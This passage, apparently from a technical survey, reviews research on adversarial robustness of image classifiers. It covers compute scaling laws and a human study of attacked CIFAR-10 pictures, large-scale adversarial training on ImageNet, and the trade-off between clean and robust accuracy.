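The result for the smaller network supports the advice to use fewer parameters and more images, but some of the 0.9-point gain may come from better image generators. Wang and colleagues had used 50 million different images, all from EDM, while some of the new network's 300 million came from generators with a better FID. The new network has fewer than 100 million parameters and was trained on far more than 10 million images, a range that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of their fit. Its success suggests that leaving out those runs did not badly distort the advice.

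### The predicted plateau

Under the formula, ten times the compute would add about 2.4 points at the record network's level, and each further tenfold increase would add less. With the best generator in the study, even unlimited compute would raise robust accuracy only to about 84%. The plateau near 90% assumes an FID of zero, which no generator has reached.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images. This would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors, which were among the fastest available when they wrote the paper. Under their formula, the best use of this compute would be a network with nearly 3 trillion parameters trained on about 45 trillion images, which would reach an accuracy of about 89%.

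The prediction of slow gains over the next few tenfold increases is fairly well supported, since the runs cover a wide range of sizes and the record network performed close to the prediction. The 10³⁰ estimate is much less well supported, because it is four billion times the compute of the largest run in the fit and depends heavily on the exact target. With the same constants, reaching 87% takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and reaching 89% takes about 10³¹. An error of 0.01 in the irreducible loss moves the plateau by 0.75 points, which would change the compute estimate by a large factor.

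The choice of formula also matters, and Bartoldson and colleagues tried three. The simplest fits a power law, with no irreducible loss, to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. The second is the formula above. The third adds a term for how poor image quality limits the benefit of more images, so it can fit all seven generator settings.

All three approaches imply that the previous record network was too large, but their predictions differ at high compute. With PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ operations, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which a linear fit converts to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. With perfect images and unlimited compute, accuracy levels off at about 90% in the second approach and 87% in the third. It never levels off in the first and simplest approach, so whether a plateau is predicted depends partly on whether the model includes an irreducible loss.

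The line that converts loss to accuracy adds another uncertainty. It fits the observed runs closely, but it would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so it must bend somewhere. Nobody has trained a robust network to near 90% accuracy, which would help show where it bends. FID is also an imperfect guide to how useful images are for training, as the comparison of StyleGAN2 with DDPM showed.

### The human study

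An irreducible loss could come from a flaw in the formula, or from test pictures that nobody can classify correctly after the attack. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues saved the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, classified each picture as one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later did the same for the original, unattacked pictures.

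On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, and GPT-4 got 44% right. Assuming both would classify the other 7,371 pictures correctly, the people's average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46% and GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. The researchers call these pictures deceptive because the attack added visible features of another class, such as a bird, a deer or a dog. In the other invalid pictures, no object is clearly recognisable.

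Such changes are possible within a budget of 8/255 because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and the network is robust. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with patterns that people don't notice, but a robust network resists many of these, so the attacker may have to change features that people also rely on. An earlier study by Gaziv and colleagues also found that people were easier to fool with pictures made to attack robust networks. The human study is evidence that changes within the budget sometimes alter a picture's true class, which RobustBench assumes they can't.

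Invalid pictures may affect training too. In one example, the ten-step attack used during training changed a picture of a horse so that people could take it for either a horse or a dog, but the network was still trained to label it "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such pictures from training, but they didn't measure how common these pictures are or whether removing them would help.

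### How much invalid pictures explain

Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between them remains about 17 points. Invalid pictures may explain why robust accuracy can't reach 100%, but nearly three quarters of the network's original errors, 1,902 in all, are on pictures that count as valid.

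The study is also too small to establish that the human limit is 90%. All three people belonged to the team that had proposed the explanation, and they received little training for the task. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which implies that they misclassified more than a tenth of the originals. At least three of the nearly ten percentage points of estimated human error therefore come from pictures that these people found hard even before the attack.

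The 90.46% could be too high for a different reason. Nobody checked whether people would classify the other 7,371 pictures correctly. The attack also targeted the network and fooled people only incidentally, so 90.46% does not measure people's accuracy against an attacker who can search for changes that fool them. Bartoldson and colleagues make the same point.

Removing invalid pictures from the test can also hide real failures. AutoAttack keeps only one successful change for each picture. If that change makes a horse look like a dog, the picture is removed, even though another permitted change might fool the network while the horse still looks like a horse. A stricter test would search for changes that fool the network but that people still classify correctly, which is close to what Bartoldson and colleagues recommend for future attacks.

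They treat the agreement between the human figure of 90.46% and the predicted plateau as support for both, but the support is weak because the two numbers measure different things. The plateau is an estimate for networks that are each attacked using their own weights, while the human figure comes from an attack on a single network, not on the humans. The third approach's plateau of about 87% matches the human figure less well.

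### An earlier and more pessimistic law

Before this study, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a direct relation between compute and robust accuracy. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 in four sizes, from 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, activation function, number of attack steps, training length, weight averaging, and number of synthetic training images (none or one million).

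They divided the runs into 19 groups by compute, took the best AutoAttack score in each group, and fitted

accuracy = 50.86 × (operations)^0.01

The constant 50.86 makes sense only if operations are counted in large units, such as trillions, but the exponent doesn't depend on the unit. An exponent of 0.01 means that ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%. But electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute. Going from 60% to 90% would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ times the compute if the formula held that far, though an exponent rounded to one digit is too imprecise for such an estimate. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it has no upper limit and accuracy can't exceed 100%.

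The growth is slow partly because Debenedetti and colleagues used no more than a million synthetic images in any run, so the extra compute went to larger networks or longer training on the same data. They noted that networks trained with synthetic images gained much more from compute than networks trained without them. Bartoldson and colleagues increased network size and data together, and their formula gives a gain of 2.4 points for ten times the compute, even though it starts from a higher accuracy.

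When Debenedetti and colleagues followed Gowal and colleagues' recipe for a WideResNet-70-16 with one million synthetic images, they reached 59.92% robust accuracy, compared with 63.58% in the original paper, despite checking the code and settings several times. Their best network reached 60.14%. A law fitted to these runs describes their version of adversarial training, and the unexplained 3.7-point gap is larger than the effect of ten times the compute in either formula. They did not repeat runs to measure chance variation, because a single large network took more than 16 days on four processors.

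A statistical model trained on 70% of the runs predicted the scores of the rest quite accurately from the training settings alone. Synthetic images, the choice of loss and the number of parameters were the most useful predictors. Weight averaging and the choice of loss made a large difference in runs without synthetic images. When synthetic images were used, both mattered less and network size mattered more.

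Other image classifiers show larger gains from size, but on easier tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that ten times as many parameters lowered the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. The attacks included random noise, masks and ordinary image damage, which don't search for the most harmful change to an image as AutoAttack does.

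### Has anyone passed 73.71%?

In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, only *MeanSparse* (2024) has a higher AutoAttack score than Bartoldson and colleagues' network. *MeanSparse* adds a component to that network, and the gain disappeared under a tailored attack.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher result that is not on the leaderboard, with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. The network is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others, instead of sliding filters across the picture. The paper compares its result with the older record of 71.07%, but the lead over the more recent 73.71% is 1.26 points, or 126 test pictures.

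The transformer has about as many parameters as a WideResNet-70-16 and was trained on Wang and colleagues' 50 million EDM images. It reached 72.17% when trained for 2,000 epochs and 74.97% when trained for 10,000. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as it does for Wang and colleagues, the longer run used 500 million samples. The record WideResNet used the same number of samples but six times as many different synthetic images.

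Wu, Song and colleagues also used a different optimiser, but on a WideResNet-28-10 it raised robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain the gain. Transformers seem to depend more on synthetic images than WideResNets do. A smaller transformer reached 56.85% accuracy under PGD when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, and 73.77% when 90% of the training images were synthetic.

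RobustBench's maintainers have not listed the transformer, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 survey of provably robust networks, still gives 74% as the best empirical result. The 74.97% is the highest reported AutoAttack score that no tailored attack has lowered, while 73.71% remains the highest on the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their laws only to WideResNets, so transformers could have different constants and a different plateau. Nobody has yet published the series of transformer runs needed to estimate them.

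## Results on ImageNet and with web-scale data

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger images than CIFAR-10. With perturbations limited to the usual 4/255, a ResNet-50 from 2021 had a robust accuracy of 35.5% under AutoAttack, and the best recent networks reach about 71%. Newer network designs and better training procedures raised robust accuracy to just under 60%. The remaining gain came mostly from training larger networks on far more images.

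### What changes with larger pictures

A 224-by-224-pixel image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images, so one epoch covers about 1,250 times as many pixel values. To save compute, most ImageNet systems take only one to three attack steps per image in training, compared with the usual seven to ten on CIFAR-10.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that using fewer attack steps during training lowers robust accuracy only slightly. They trained a network with 29 million parameters for 50 epochs, and its robust accuracy was 46.4% with one attack step and 47.5% with two. In a run of 300 epochs, going from two steps to three raised robust accuracy from 49.5% to 50.2%. The one-step run didn't suffer the sudden collapse seen on CIFAR-10, probably in part because the gradient stays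 more accurate over a smaller perturbation budget.

The smaller perturbation budget used for ImageNet, 4/255 rather than the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, also makes ImageNet scores look better by comparison. One of Singh and colleagues' largest networks had 56.1% robust accuracy at 4/255 but 30.4% at 8/255. Another 25 epochs of training at 8/255 raised the second figure to only 33.2%.

ImageNet classifiers resize each picture before processing it, so users can choose the resolution. A higher resolution gives the attacker more values to change, which should lower robust accuracy according to Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument. Singh and colleagues found that moderate increases raised it instead. They trained their networks at 224 by 224 pixels, but all of them were most robust when tested at 256 or 288. At 256, the network with 56.1% robust accuracy reached 57.3%, and its clean accuracy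 rose from 75.9% to 76.9%. At a budget of 8/255, the attacker's advantage grew faster with resolution, and robust accuracy was 2.5 points lower at 320 pixels than at 224.

The robustness test is less thorough on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes, which covers all of them on CIFAR-10 but under 1% of the 999 on ImageNet. RobustBench also uses only 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images, so a score near 56% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

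### Early training on ImageNet

In 2016, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* applied adversarial training to ImageNet and obtained robustness to one-step attacks. Some of the networks did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones, an effect the paper calls label leaking. The attack used the correct label to compute each change, and the networks had learned to exploit regularities in those changes. Higher accuracy on attacked pictures is therefore suspicious, and networks that collapse during one-step training on CIFAR-10 can show it too.

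In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a 152-layer residual network (ResNet-152) against a much stronger attack, with 30 PGD steps and a budget of 16/255. For each image, the attack tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. They tested the network with the same kind of attack, extended to 2,000 steps.

Their scores are not comparable with AutoAttack scores, despite the large budget, because making a classifier mistake a cat for a randomly chosen class, such as a bridge, is harder than causing any wrong answer. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes the usual ImageNet test, which has a budget of 4/255 and allows any wrong answer, as harder to defend against.

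Xie and Yuille first trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, which gave 20.9% accuracy under attack. Training on adversarial images alone raised this to 39.2%. With mixed training, accuracy kept falling as they gave the PGD attack more steps, so tests with few steps overstated robustness, whereas accuracy levelled off when they trained on adversarial images alone.

Xie and Yuille traced the problem to the averages that batch normalisation uses. Attacked pictures produced larger averages and more variation than clean ones, so averages over a mixed batch suited neither kind. They therefore gave each kind its own normalisation layers and shared all other layers. The network's accuracy under attack was 38.3% with the layers for attacked pictures, almost as high as that of a network trained only on attacked pictures. With the other set of layers, its accuracy on clean pictures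 was 79.3%, slightly higher than an ordinary network's.

No single classifier achieves both scores, because someone has to choose a set of normalisation layers before classifying a picture, without knowing whether it has been attacked. The experiment does show that the weakness of mixed training came largely from normalisation. Addepalli and colleagues later used separate layers in the same way for strongly distorted pictures.

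Xie and Yuille also made the network deeper, up to 638 layers. They report that robustness kept improving substantially, although ordinary classifiers gain little from more layers at that depth.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) normally starts with a patch stem, which cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into a list of numbers in one step. A convolutional stem instead uses four small convolutional layers, each of which halves the resolution. ConvNeXt, a modern redesign of the residual network, starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so its convolutional stem needs only two such layers.

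Singh and colleagues tested both stems on small versions of the two designs, which have 22 to 29 million parameters. They then improved the training in stages. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it and gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | ConvNeXt, patch stem | ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | ViT, patch stem | ViT, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
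| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary classifier | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Starting adversarial training from the weights of an ordinary classifier added between 4.5 and 9.9 points. That classifier isn't robust, and Singh and colleagues trained it only on ImageNet, so the gain doesn't come from extra data. Adversarial training on ImageNet is hard to get started and sometimes fails completely, but weights that already classify clean images well make the first epochs easier.

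Starting from the weights of an ordinary classifier also makes heavy augmentation possible. On CIFAR-10, strong distortions at first barely helped adversarial training. On ImageNet, a randomly initialized ConvNeXt failed to train with heavy augmentation, but one that started from an ordinary classifier gained about five points from it. The transformers gained almost nothing at 50 epochs and improved only with longer training.

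ConvNeXt leads the transformer by 5.3 points with random starting weights and patch stems, but by only 1.4 points with the full training procedure and convolutional stems. Much of the apparent weakness of transformers therefore came from how researchers trained them. For example, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 34.62% for a ViT-B, the medium-sized standard version, trained for only ten epochs to save time. The ViT-B from *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* reached 53.50% after 300 epochs. The two training procedures also differ in other ways, so training length may not explain the whole gap.

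The convolutional stem helped most against types of attack not used in training, though Singh and colleagues don't know why. They trained the networks only against ℓ∞ changes but also tested them against changes limited by straight-line length (ℓ2) and by the sum of the sizes of the changes to pixel values (ℓ1). With 300 epochs of training, the new stem raised ConvNeXt's ℓ∞ accuracy by less than a percentage point, its ℓ2 accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4%, and its ℓ1 accuracy from 14.9% to 24.5%.

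Network size also had a large effect. With two attack steps, 50 epochs and convolutional stems, ConvNeXts with 29, 50 and 89 million parameters reached 47.5%, 52.4% and 54.4%. On CIFAR-10, a similar gain of seven to eight points took about 24 times as many parameters. Larger ordinary classifiers also tend to be more accurate, so better starting weights may explain part of the ImageNet gain.

Singh and colleagues' best ConvNeXt at this size reached 56.3% after longer training with three attack steps. A ViT-B with a convolutional stem reached 54.7%, but its ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracies were seven to nine points higher than those of a similarly trained ConvNeXt, so which design is more robust depends on the type of attack.

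### AdvXL: a cheap first stage and a short second one

ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures limit how much a very large network can learn. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained networks with up to a billion parameters on more than a billion web pictures. Their method, AdvXL, divides training into two stages:

1. In the long first stage, the network trains on pictures reduced to 112 by 112 pixels, usually with a single attack step. A quarter of the pixels means a quarter of the patches, so each pass takes about a quarter of the compute.
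2. In the short second stage, the network trains on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three attack steps.

They tested this on a ViT-B and ImageNet alone, using 20-step PGD. The first stage gave 39.3% robust accuracy, and the second raised it to 52.5%. Using full-size images in the first stage too gave 54.5%, but that stage took four times as much compute. Using two or three attack steps in the first stage made almost no difference, giving 52.6% and 52.5%. The network apparently needs strong attacks only near the end of training.

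Shrinking the images, which keeps the whole object visible, worked better than hiding parts of them. When the network received only a random quarter of the patches, which saves as much compute as shrinking, robust accuracy was 46.5%.

Web pictures come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL handles them with the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions. The text network converts a caption into a list of numbers, and the network being trained does the same for the picture. For picture i in a batch, the loss is

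loss = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and τ is a constant adjusted during training. The full loss also compares each caption with all the pictures, and averages the losses from the two directions. Suppose a batch has three captions, and the values of s/τ for one picture are 6 for its own caption and 2 for each of the others. The formula then assigns the right caption a probability of 96%, for a loss of 0.04. If an attacker changes the picture so that the values become 3, 3 and 2, the probability falls to 42% and the loss rises to 0.86.

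The attacker changes only the picture, and the text network's weights stay fixed. The text network can also convert class names into lists of numbers that serve as a classifier's weights. AdvXL is therefore an adversarially trained image-text encoder as well as an image classifier, although its training also includes ImageNet's labelled pictures.

### Separate effects of network and data size

Wang, Li and colleagues varied the network, the dataset and the length of training. ViT-L and ViT-H are larger than ViT-B. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled pictures in 19,000 classes, LAION-400M has 400 million pictures with captions, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion, selected more carefully. The fourth and fifth columns give percentages on clean pictures and under 20-step PGD:

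| Network | Dataset added to ImageNet | Pictures processed in first stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
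| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-B to ViT-L added 2.2 points, but moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 2.2 points. The larger network needed more varied images to be worthwhile, which is consistent with the CIFAR-10 scaling law, where the network and dataset should grow together.

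For ViT-L, adding ImageNet-21K without changing the number of images processed raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points, and tripling that number added another 2.2. In preliminary tests on ImageNet alone, longer training had brought diminishing gains. The last two rows differ in network, dataset and training length, so the six-point gain between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

More data also changed which design did better. On ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt-B beat a ViT-B of nearly the same size by 54.2% to 52.5%. With LAION-400M, a ViT-L beat a ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. The ViT-L has about 50% more parameters, however, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

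The largest AdvXL network, ViT-g, has about a billion parameters. Wang, Li and colleagues trained it on DataComp-1B, with a brief final stage at 336 by 336 pixels. Its accuracy was 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. The best earlier network, a Swin-L (a transformer that compares patches within small windows), had reached 59.6% under AutoAttack. A ViT-H trained the same way reached 69.8%, so the increase in size from ViT-H to ViT-g contributed only 1.2 points of the 11.4-point improvement.

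Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training took about 12 times as much compute as the earlier record, and that training on the same number of pictures at full resolution, with strong attacks throughout, would have taken about 250 times as much. AdvXL also reached accuracies of 70.4% against ℓ2 changes and 46.7% against ℓ1 changes, neither of which it had trained on. These were about 13 to 14 points above the earlier bests.

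The highest AutoAttack score reported for ImageNet appears to be 71.54%, from Wu, Huang and colleagues' *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (October 2025). They used synthetic images and larger networks, and had to counter swings in the training loss that led to overfitting. Their lead over AdvXL is about half a point, smaller than the standard error if they tested on RobustBench's 5,000 images. The result is more interesting as evidence about synthetic images, because five million of them had added less than a point in Gowal and colleagues' earlier ImageNet test.

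### Scale without adversarial training

Most large image classifiers have had no adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues, in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified pictures that the network gets wrong after the change. Averaged over six kinds of test, it followed two fitted lines:

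success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(training pictures)

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

Both slopes are in percentage points. Ten times as many training images would lower a success rate of 30% by 3.2 points, to about 26.8%, whereas a relative reduction of 3.2% would lower it only to about 29%.

The first line overstates the effect of data because the networks trained on more pictures also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times the data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times the parameters still lowered it by 12.53. By this estimate, increasing the data from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures lowers the success rate by about two points, compared with more than 13 according to the first line alone.

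How training pictures are selected seems to matter more than how many there are. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million carefully selected pictures without labels. Versions of SigLIP, an image-text encoder, came close but were trained on about 155 times as many pictures. Most CLIP networks did worse than the amount of their training data predicted, perhaps because pictures and captions from the web are often poor. For any one CLIP design, though, more data nearly always helped.

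One of the six tests randomly alters hue, saturation, contrast or brightness. Two lay geometric patterns over the picture, and a fourth manipulates objects in it. The last two use existing collections, one of pictures with damage such as noise and blur, the other of artistic versions of ImageNet classes, such as drawings. The tests have no perturbation budget, so the changes can be large and easy to see, but the changes don't depend on the network's weights. A low success rate therefore shows that a network handles unusual pictures well, but it is little evidence of how the network would do against PGD.

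Such robustness can be narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues continued training a ResNet-50 with geometric patterns overlaid on half of the pictures. The network then resisted patterns with new shapes and rotations, but not new colours. Six people who classified pictures under one of the strongest patterns stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of opacity.

Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so their results don't show how undefended CLIP or SigLIP networks would perform under a white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues found that extra photographs gave no robustness to PGD without adversarial training. One of the 36 networks, a CLIP model, trained on DataComp-1B, as AdvXL's largest networks did, but without adversarial examples, so AdvXL's 71.0% doesn't indicate how that network would score under AutoAttack.

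## The effect on ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures. On average, the networks on RobustBench are about 8 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 9 on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a related design. Researchers disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, but extra training images recover part of it. Other training methods use adversarial examples to slightly raise accuracy on unaltered pictures, but they don't make a network robust to attack.

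Lower clean accuracy also limits robustness, because robust error, as Zhang and colleagues define it, includes clean error. A network with 87% clean accuracy therefore can't have more than 87% robust accuracy.

### How much accuracy is lost

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same design would be after ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with several ordinary references. The table gives the average loss in percentage points. The last two columns use public leaderboards of ordinary classifiers:

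| Test | Robust networks | Same or related design | Same design only | Median ordinary classifier | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.9 |

The gap to the best ordinary classifier is larger because that classifier also has a better design and often far more training data. The best CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5%, while a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% with ordinary training, so 3.5 points of the gap are unrelated to adversarial training. On ImageNet, the best result is 91.0% from CoCa, a network trained on huge collections of pictures and captions. Bunzel also lists 91.0% as the best result without extra data, so the leaderboard's labels for extra data are unreliable.

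Comparing networks of the same design gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, but many designs have no published accuracy after ordinary training. For 94 of the 184 networks with a design match, Bunzel used a related design instead. For example, the reference for a WideResNet-70-16 is a WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is lower than the accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10, although the 70-16 is more than seven times as large as either. The 70-16 would probably be more accurate than its reference after ordinary training, so the estimated loss is probably too small.

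On CIFAR-100, the approximate matches seem to exaggerate the loss of accuracy. Bunzel puts the most robust network, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its reference. This implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point average for exact matches covers only ten networks, but it is more believable than the 17.5-point average.

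Exact matches can still differ in training. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks used additional data, which tends to raise clean accuracy, and the ImageNet reference networks were trained with an older procedure that later ones have improved on. Both differences make the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made a more controlled comparison in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They trained one residual network design on CIFAR-10 with different limits on perturbation size, using either adversarial images alone or equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Ordinary training gave 92.20% accuracy on clean images.

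| Budget | Clean accuracy, attacked only | Clean accuracy, half clean | Robust accuracy, attacked only | Robust accuracy, half clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

The loss of clean accuracy grows from 2.6 points at the smallest perturbation budget to 12.6 at the largest. At 8/255, including clean images in training recovers 5.2 points of clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Lowering the weight β in TRADES has a similar effect.

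The most robust recent networks also have above-average clean accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison of 98 CIFAR-10 networks, the ten most robust average 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. All ten used additional photographs or synthetic images in training.

### A problem where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued that some conflict between clean and robust accuracy may be inherent in the data. They proved this for an artificial problem with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each "picture" consists of d + 1 numbers, called features:

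x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

xᵢ = η · y + noise, for i = 2, …, d + 1

The noise is normal, independent for each feature, and has a standard deviation of 1. The feature x₁ is reliable because it is always 1 or −1, so a small change can't reverse its sign. But if p = 0.95, x₁ indicates the wrong class 5% of the time.

The other d features are weak. If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature gives the correct class only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d, or 0.01, while the mean stays at 0.03 · y. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. Together, the weak features give higher clean accuracy than the reliable one.

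An attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06 · y from every weak feature. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03 · y to −0.03 · y, and the accuracy of the averaging classifier falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can have the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

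robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

The proof relies on the fact that the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Let u be the classifier's error rate on clean pictures whose reliable feature agrees with the class, and v its error rate when the reliable feature is wrong. Then

clean error = p · u + (1 − p) · v

Take a picture of class +1 with x₁ = +1. After the attack, it looks like a clean picture of class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier answers +1 only as often as it would make a mistake on such a picture, which is v on average. The same reasoning for x₁ = −1 gives u, so under this attack

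robust accuracy = p · v + (1 − p) · u

Robust accuracy can be high only if the classifier makes many mistakes on clean pictures in which the reliable feature is misleading. Suppose that feature matches the label in 95% of pictures (p = 0.95). A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can then misclassify at most 20% of the clean pictures in which the feature is misleading (v ≤ 20%), which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy.

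More training data wouldn't help, because the theorem applies to every classifier, including one chosen with full knowledge of the problem. In Schmidt and colleagues' artificial problem, by contrast, a classifier trained on enough data can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy.

To see whether real pictures contain such weak features, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digits 5 and 7 in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the class, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain level of correlation. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was even more robust than the adversarially trained one. This supports the distinction between reliable and weak features, but an experiment with linear digit classifiers can't show that recognising photographs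 requires weak features.

### How far apart real classes are

In the artificial problem, a small change can turn a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real pictures are this close together by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture of a different class. An attacker can turn two pictures into the same image only if the distance between them is at most twice the attack budget.

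| Dataset | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training pictures | Smallest distance, test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet combines some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels.

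They then proved that when classes are this far apart, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible picture of each class, then chooses the closest class. Suppose a picture of a cat is 0.212 from the nearest picture of a dog, and an attacker moves it by 0.031. It is now at most 0.031 from a picture of a cat and at least 0.181 from any picture of a dog, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

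Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy isn't inherent in image classification. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem assumes that an attacker can change inputs enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other, and that normally distributed noise makes the two classes overlap even without an attack. Neither condition seems to hold for the datasets in the table.

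The perfect classifier needs to know every possible picture of each class. Someone with only the training pictures can't build it, because the training picture nearest to a new picture of a cat may well show a dog. The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they seem. An ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel value that differs most, out of 3,072 on CIFAR-10, so almost any two unrelated photographs will be far apart. The distances also cover only pictures in the dataset, and an attacker can create others. In Bartoldson and colleagues' human study, some of the changes an attacker is allowed to make led people to see a different class.

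*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can find a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy. The paper argues that these two facts don't guarantee that the learner can find a classifier that is both perfectly robust and perfectly accurate on clean data.

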